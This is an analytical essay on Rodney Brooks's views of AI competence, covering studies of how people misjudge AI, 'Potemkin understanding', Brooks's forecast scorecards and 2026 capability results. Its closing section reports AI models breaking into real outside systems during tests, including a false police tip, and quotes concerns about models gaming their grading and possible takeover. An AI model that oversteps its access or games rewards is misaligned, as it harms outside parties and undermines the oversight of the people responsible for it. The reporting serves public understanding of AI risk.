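The new claim is harder to test. Competence in Brooks's original sense is a set of tasks, and anyone can check whether a system does them. In the 2024 post, he treats reasoning as a process and argues that LLMs don't reason because they aren't doing what humans do when they reason. A correct answer to a reasoning problem therefore wouldn't count against him. "Reason" also looks like a suitcase word, like "think". Brooks does give a practical reason not to apply it to LLMs, which is that people who do so make gross errors in predicting how well the technology will work. Researchers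 had begun to study such predictions.

### What people infer from an AI's answers

Some of the results are largely what Brooks would expect. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people, comparing AI agents with themselves, tended to overestimate how well the agents would do. People also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

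In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tried to measure how people generalize from an LLM's answer on one question to its ability to answer another, which they call the human generalization function. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard AI tests, and the survey collected 18,972 such judgments. In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs produced no change in the estimate. People generalized between questions that seemed related, as Brooks's first law says, but they didn't infer from one success that the LLM was competent at everything. A statistical model fitted to the data predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32%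 after a right one.

The team then asked how well these beliefs matched the real accuracy of eight LLMs. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be a person's belief that it will. Each question then scores

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where α is the extra weight on wrong answers. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best average score (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), at 0.569. With α at 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence. That supports Brooks, but only weakly. At the second setting the score depends almost entirely on how far people doubted answers that turned out wrong, so the gap between the two models is one or two percentage points of misplaced belief. The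 beliefs were also estimates from the statistical model.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found larger errors. They tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average adult, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. Then 911 participants, who were rewarded for accuracy, estimated how likely ChatGPT was to solve particular problems. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

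Participants' average estimate was 80%, which is almost exactly right, so they did not greatly overestimate ChatGPT's overall performance. But they were poor at predicting where it would make mistakes, which is an error of the kind Brooks describes.

The two economists call the error human projection, and write it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ·δₕ + (1 − λ)·δₐ,

where δₕ is how hard the problem is for humans, δₐ is how hard it actually is for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the observer projects. Someone with λ at 1 assumes that whatever people find hard, machines will find hard too. Projection also affects what people learn from an answer. Among humans, failing an easy problem is a stronger sign of low ability than failing a hard one. Participants who saw ChatGPT fail an easy problem duly lowered their estimates more, and those who saw it solve a hard one raised them more.

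In a second experiment, 117 people each chose sixty times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI. The experimenters chose the problems so that humans solved 78% of one type and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of both. Giving each type to whichever was better at it would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for always using the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the instructions presented it as a plain black box, 15% did. This fits Brooks's later point about the appeal of machines that seem human.

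The clearest example of people underestimating an AI is the pair's field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dewey was highly accurate overall, but about 900 current and expectant parents saw real exchanges in which it had given a useless answer. Half saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the second group, and only 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of the first. The parents judged the chatbot as they would a human adviser, for whom a strange mistake would be good evidence of incompetence.

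The most recent experiment tests whether people's beliefs about an assistant carry over between unrelated tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with a different fixed accuracy for each. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires, so a mistaken first impression lasts. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as rational. That seems too strict, since an assistant that is good at one thing may well come from a company that makes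 good assistants.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 participants identical runs of right and wrong predictions and told them that the predictions came from an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised expectations most when participants believed that the forecaster was human. So people do apply to machines the patterns they expect of humans, as Brooks says, but less strongly than they apply them to humans, and they sometimes trust machines too little as a result.

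### Correct definitions, wrong examples

These experiments concern observers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied the models, starting from an argument very close to Brooks's. A short exam can test whether people understand a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Call f an interpretation of a concept, meaning a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and call f* the correct one. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if

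for every interpretation f that a human might hold, f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. This holds for LLMs only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise, a model can pass the test and still have the concept wrong, which the paper calls *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin's fake villages.

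The team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example on request and 40% of the time at editing one. The paper gives a failure rate of 55% for deciding whether something was an example, but on a scale where random guessing scores 100%, which means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

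In a further test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04, although DeepSeek-R1 was about as bad as the other models at using the concepts.

This is good evidence that a correct definition from an LLM of that period was a much weaker sign of understanding than one from a student. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had been fooled, and their support for the claim that people would not fail in this way consists of examples of the errors. Their results also fit poorly with the claim that LLMs "cannot reason at all", because a model that writes a valid example on request 60% of the time seems to have a patchy grasp of the concept.

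### What a strange failure proves

Brooks's evidence that LLMs cannot reason was largely a collection of strange failures. A person who thought a smaller car would help with the table would have a serious gap in understanding, but concluding the same about an LLM means judging a machine by a rule that works for people. His first law describes this mistake, and the parents who gave up on Dewey made it too.

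In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows how to conjugate "swim", and someone who gets lost in a very long sentence is limited by memory rather than knowledge of grammar. Brooks warns of good performance with little competence behind it, but Chomsky's distinction also allows for competence that poor performance conceals.

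Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should allow for the gap between performance and competence in machines, as psychologists already do with infants. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they may drop toys just because their hands are clumsy. For example, among machines, he describes a network that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who have to choose from such labels agree with it more often than chance.

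The method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Nine image networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance on whether the shapes were the same, and Firestone finds no outside constraint that would explain this failure. So failures can count as evidence against competence, but only after somebody has ruled out other explanations. Brooks doesn't try to rule them out for the table and the car.

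In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss a puzzle almost the same as his. A small experimental model has to fill the gap in a sentence about a person making lamps out of glow sticks and jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model can run its internal calculation for more or fewer rounds before it answers. After a few rounds it favours "jars", which is wrong, and after more it favours "glow sticks". Its training is the same in both cases, so the wrong answer shows only that it stopped too early.

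Brooks's other argument is based on how LLMs work, so it doesn't depend on their failures. But training a network to predict the next word doesn't settle what it does internally to predict well. Millière and Rathkopf cite a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It formed a general method for the sums, though for a while the answers it had memorised earlier interfered. They use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a method can't be real competence if humans use a different one. They think a method should be judged by whether it works on new cases.

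There is a practical reply to all this, and it suits Brooks's interests as a builder of products. A user with a wrong answer gains nothing from learning that the model could have found the right one under better conditions. He told *IEEE Spectrum*, as Futurism quotes him, that when he asked LLMs about obscure programming problems they were completely wrong half the time, and that he would lose two or three hours on a bad hint. If a hint is right with probability p and then saves S hours, and a wrong one costs C hours, it is worth following only when

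p·S > (1 − p)·C.

If half the hints were good, a good one would have to save Brooks more than the two or three hours he lost to a bad one for the hints to save him time overall. Long jobs are harder still, because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't detect its own errors will complete ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time.

By the same inequality, even a model with a modest p is useful if a competent person can check its answer in a minute, because C is then tiny. Brooks reported in 2023 that some programmers found they were many times more productive with ChatGPT, because they needed only a rough start and could finish the code themselves. His advice to keep a knowledgeable person in the loop follows from the inequality whether or not LLMs reason. How much that person has to do depends on p, which has to be measured again for each new model and kind of task.

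## 2026: Brooks's forecasts and the record

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He complained that people who make wild predictions about AI take no responsibility for being wrong, and he promised to score his own every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In 2026 he published his eighth scorecard, as well as a July post that shortened the list and an August post on why new technology takes so long to matter. By then AI systems had also done several things that his earlier remarks gave readers no reason to expect.

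### What he forecast

Brooks labels each forecast. *NET 2030* means "no earlier than 2030", *BY 2030* means the event will have happened by then, and a forecast with both labels gives a window. *NIML* means "not in my lifetime", or not before 2050.

Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of a technology already existed. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he put it a long way off, even when physics allowed it. If only prototypes existed, he still did not expect it very soon. He thought a technology might come soon only if it was already in wide use and needed gradual improvement, and even then people might be slow to adopt it. His example of slow adoption was IPv6, a standard that gives the internet far more addresses. Engineers defined it in 1996. His method would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most a little over 20% of any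 category of traffic. In AI, he expected "point solutions", each good for one job, for a long time.

The table lists the predictions most relevant to competence, with Brooks's verdicts from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and his July post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Forecast | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
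| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not easily fall into recognisable patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo yet, and both product dates "in real danger" |
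| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open, with very slow progress on jointed hands |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Right, called 18 months early |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

Brooks says he was lucky to get the year of the next big thing right and had no idea that it would be LLMs. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. An LLM is also a very large deep network, so it is odd to call it something beyond deep learning. When a reader objected in 2018 that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he meant only that the hype would move to a new "poster child". He was right about that, but his forecast was more about which technique would get attention than about what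 machines can do.

Brooks judged his 2018 forecast about a conversational agent more strictly than its wording required. He accepted that ChatGPT does not fall into recognisable patterns, but said that an LLM has no memory it can update apart from the text in front of it. In January 2026 he also required the agent to talk as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which he hadn't asked for in 2018.

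The dog forecast has the opposite problem. One reader pointed out in 2018 that the robot only has to *seem* like a dog, so its designers can take shortcuts. The reader expected that within five years there would be robots people could enjoy like pets. If Brooks is right that people readily credit machines with abilities they lack, a robot might seem as faithful as a dog long before it actually is.

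### How he scores himself

Brooks's own summary is that the forecasts held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. How much credit that earns him depends on the labels. Let T be the year in which something happens, with T infinite if it never does. Then

NET y is right if T ≥ y, and BY y is right if T ≤ y.

A NET forecast counts as correct even if the event never happens. Someone who expected dexterous robot hands in 2031 and someone who thought they would never arrive could both have written NET 2030. In an early scorecard, Brooks said he might recolour a NET forecast as too optimistic if the event still hadn't happened years after the date.

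In July 2026, Brooks gave early verdicts on seven of his forecasts dated 2026 to 2028. Six said that something would happen no earlier than (NET) a given year, and he counted all six as right because too little had happened for the events to come sooner. The seventh said that by 2026 tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week, and he admitted he had been too optimistic.

Still, a "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is risky when others expect the event sooner. Brooks's cautious forecasts about self-driving cars could have proved wrong, but they mostly held up. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none has come true.

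The list is a much weaker test of his judgment of AI software. It has no entry for writing computer programs, proving theorems or doing office work, and AI later advanced a great deal in these areas. He could therefore score well on the list and still have badly underestimated AI.

Brooks's most doubtful verdict concerns Waymo. In 2018 he gave 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless taxi service in a major US city that would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He added a category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark himself wrong. It covers cases where a promised technology appears to have arrived but people are quietly doing part of the work.

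By July 2026 Brooks counted three groups of people supporting Waymo's cars. Customer agents answer passengers' calls, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn the other way, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars could depend on human help. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that answers came late, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

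Brooks has a point, because robot taxis were supposed to save the cost of a driver, and remote staff also cost money. But someone who confirms an occasional decision isn't driving the car, and most passengers would call a taxi with an empty driver's seat driverless. In July 2026 Brooks agreed to count Waymo's kind of service toward another forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. That makes the forecast less likely to come true, but it probably still will, since Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026. Under the same standard, though, his NET 2032 forecast looks wrong by eight years. His only remaining defense would be his complaint that a Waymo often won't stop at his house.

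### From narrow ability to slow deployment

The August post, Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people go wrong by confusing four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research.** A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Brooks counts some sixty years from the artificial neurons of 1960 to LLMs.
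- **Hype.** An idea can go from obscurity to the business pages very quickly. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find a bus with AI advertisements that weren't about agents.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes twenty years or more, even though copies cost nothing, because businesses are slow to rebuild themselves around it. Hardware takes longer.
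- **Reshaping the economy.** Electricity in homes, air travel and shipping containers each needed more than fifty years of continuous deployment.

A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years now that generative AI had arrived. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every example in his post. He compared the reader to someone who wants to be alive when Jesus returns, and wrote that there was no reason to think this time was different except the wish to be among the chosen.

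That reply describes a motive, but the reader had asked about speed, and there is some evidence on that. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In October, Infobae reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's LLM, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. A company that makes LLMs will adopt them sooner than a hospital or a bank, and a low price does not make a business reorganise itself, but these figures are still reasons to ask the reader's question. Another reason comes from Brooks's own January scorecard, where he says he did not foresee that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow by 38% a year for eight years.

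In his 2015 Edge essay, Brooks argued that machines could do one task but nothing related to it. *Four Time Scales*, from August, barely depends on that claim. It argues that even fully competent machines would take decades to deploy, because factories, offices and city streets would have to change first. Brooks has also become less critical of the software. In January 2026 he wrote of "real progress" in coding assistants, which he called a narrow use, and he credited companies that constrain LLMs. His argument about slow deployment is better supported than the one about narrow ability, and a new benchmark result can't refute it, but it concerns the economy and leaves open how capable the machines are.

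### What AI software can do now

In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student could after a month of a first programming class. He concluded that AI was a long way from being better than people at writing AI. His remark was about the programs of the time, and he put no date on the conclusion. Nine years later, AI looks much closer to that point. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for the best public models on newer, harder tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually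 match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Brooks's claim that LLMs cannot reason at all has fared worse. In January 2025 he attributed their good answers to "essentially looking up the question in the weights", the numbers a network learns in training. A model can't solve a previously unsolved problem that way. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's counterexample proves the answer is no, as the blog Matemáticas y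 sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). A week earlier OpenAI had released AI solutions to two problems that the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the big open problems of optimisation.

Brooks could still say that Claude doesn't reason as a mathematician does. But he refused to say that LLMs reason because he wanted to save people from gross errors of prediction, and anyone who believed him would have made such an error here. His claim that LLMs need to be boxed in by outside mechanisms held up better. Both Claude's counterexample and one of OpenAI's two results went through computer proof checkers, which are mechanisms of that kind.

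Most jobs, unlike mathematics, have no proof checker. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its own earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best of these models still fell short on nearly three projects in five, at a time when AI was settling questions that had defeated mathematicians. No human worker has that mix of abilities, and anyone who judged Claude by its proofs, as they would a person, would expect far too much of it as a freelancer. In this respect, Brooks's account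 of how observers go wrong fits the AI of 2026 quite well.

Confident wrong answers are still common too, though not in every model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Brooks treats made-up answers as a natural result of picking likely next words. The low Gemini figures suggest that developers can greatly reduce them.

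### Robots

Brooks has done much better on robots. In March 2023 he forecast that up to 2030 nobody in robotics would find a viable and "meaningful" use for what he called the "serious power" of GPTs, the family of LLMs behind ChatGPT. He argued that an LLM cannot connect words to the physical world, so a robot taking instructions from one would be like a person listening to Klingon. Researchers have since built models that take in images as well as words and output movements, which weakens his argument. The forecast has four years left, and its outcome will be open to dispute because words like "serious" and "meaningful" are vague.

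By 2026 Brooks had a better reason, based on a distinction he drew in 1991. A robot is *situated* if it responds to the world around it here and now, and *embodied* if it has to deal with the forces and movements of its own body. A robot that holds a conversation and makes facial expressions is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed has to be both, because it must sense the person's weight shifting and give way or push back. Brooks thinks that current training methods ignore forces and inertia and so turn robots into "apps with legs and arms".

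In his January scorecard, Brooks wrote that humanoid robots had still not demonstrated any practical work and could not get up after a fall or recharge themselves, and that company plans for putting them in homes relied on remote operators. He also cited a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that many leaders of humanoid companies thought their own products were overhyped. In July he added that the "homes" used in demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear paths and no people in them.

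Brooks is optimistic about robots in general. In his September 2025 slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, he calls this a golden age for deploying them, thanks to cheap cameras from smartphones and motors and batteries from electric scooters. His current company, Robust.AI, has wheeled robots in warehouses and factories across North America, and he says they run without remote operators. He therefore has a commercial interest in the view that plain wheeled machines beat humanoids, though he also has more experience than most people in selling both.

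He expects the wait to be long mainly because of reliability. In January 2025 he repeated a rule that a robot needs at least ten years after a good laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. A robot that does 100 tasks a day would fail about once in ten days at 99.9%, and once in 100 days at 99.99%. METR's time horizons, by contrast, are for tasks that models complete half the time. Failures matter less in programming, where a job can be run again, than in nursing, where a robot could drop a patient.

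### Harm without broad competence

Brooks's 2015 conclusion was about danger as well as promise, and it can be compared with incidents from 2026. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and *The Indian Express* (September 2026).

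Much of this fits what Brooks expected. The trouble came early, was mild and well short of any threat to society, and followed from a failure to box the models in. People also responded, though not always quickly. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of those actions was a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

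The incidents fit less well with his reasons for telling people to relax. He argued in 2014 and 2017 that a machine could not be a serious threat without its own intentions and a deep understanding of people. These models did limited but real harm with no sign of malice. They had the technical skill of a good human intruder but lacked the judgment that would probably have made a person stop and check whether the target was real. Brooks normally treats the gap between performance and competence as a reason to fear machines less, but in these incidents it was part of the danger. Slow deployment doesn't help either, because the models did this in the laboratory's own tests, before any customer was involved.

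The incidents don't settle Brooks's older dispute with Russell over whether a machine that understood the harm it was causing would stop. The models had been told that nothing was real, so they may not have understood that they were causing harm.

Some researchers now expect much worse in the near future. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

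In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would obviously outdo radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Brooks pointed out in January 2025 that the world needed more radiologists than ever. That is a fair reason to discount Hinton's dates, but it is a weaker objection to Christiano, who argues from what training rewards rather than from an impressive demonstration.

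In his 2026 posts Brooks himself warns about unfinished products, such as LLMs that invent legal precedents, taxis that block streets and walking robots that could fall on people. He says that LLMs can't simply be "released into the wild as they come straight from training". His time scales would be a strong reason to doubt Christiano's three years if a takeover needed millions of robots, or the willing cooperation of businesses that take twenty years to change their software. They would be a much weaker reason if a takeover could happen through computers that are already connected.
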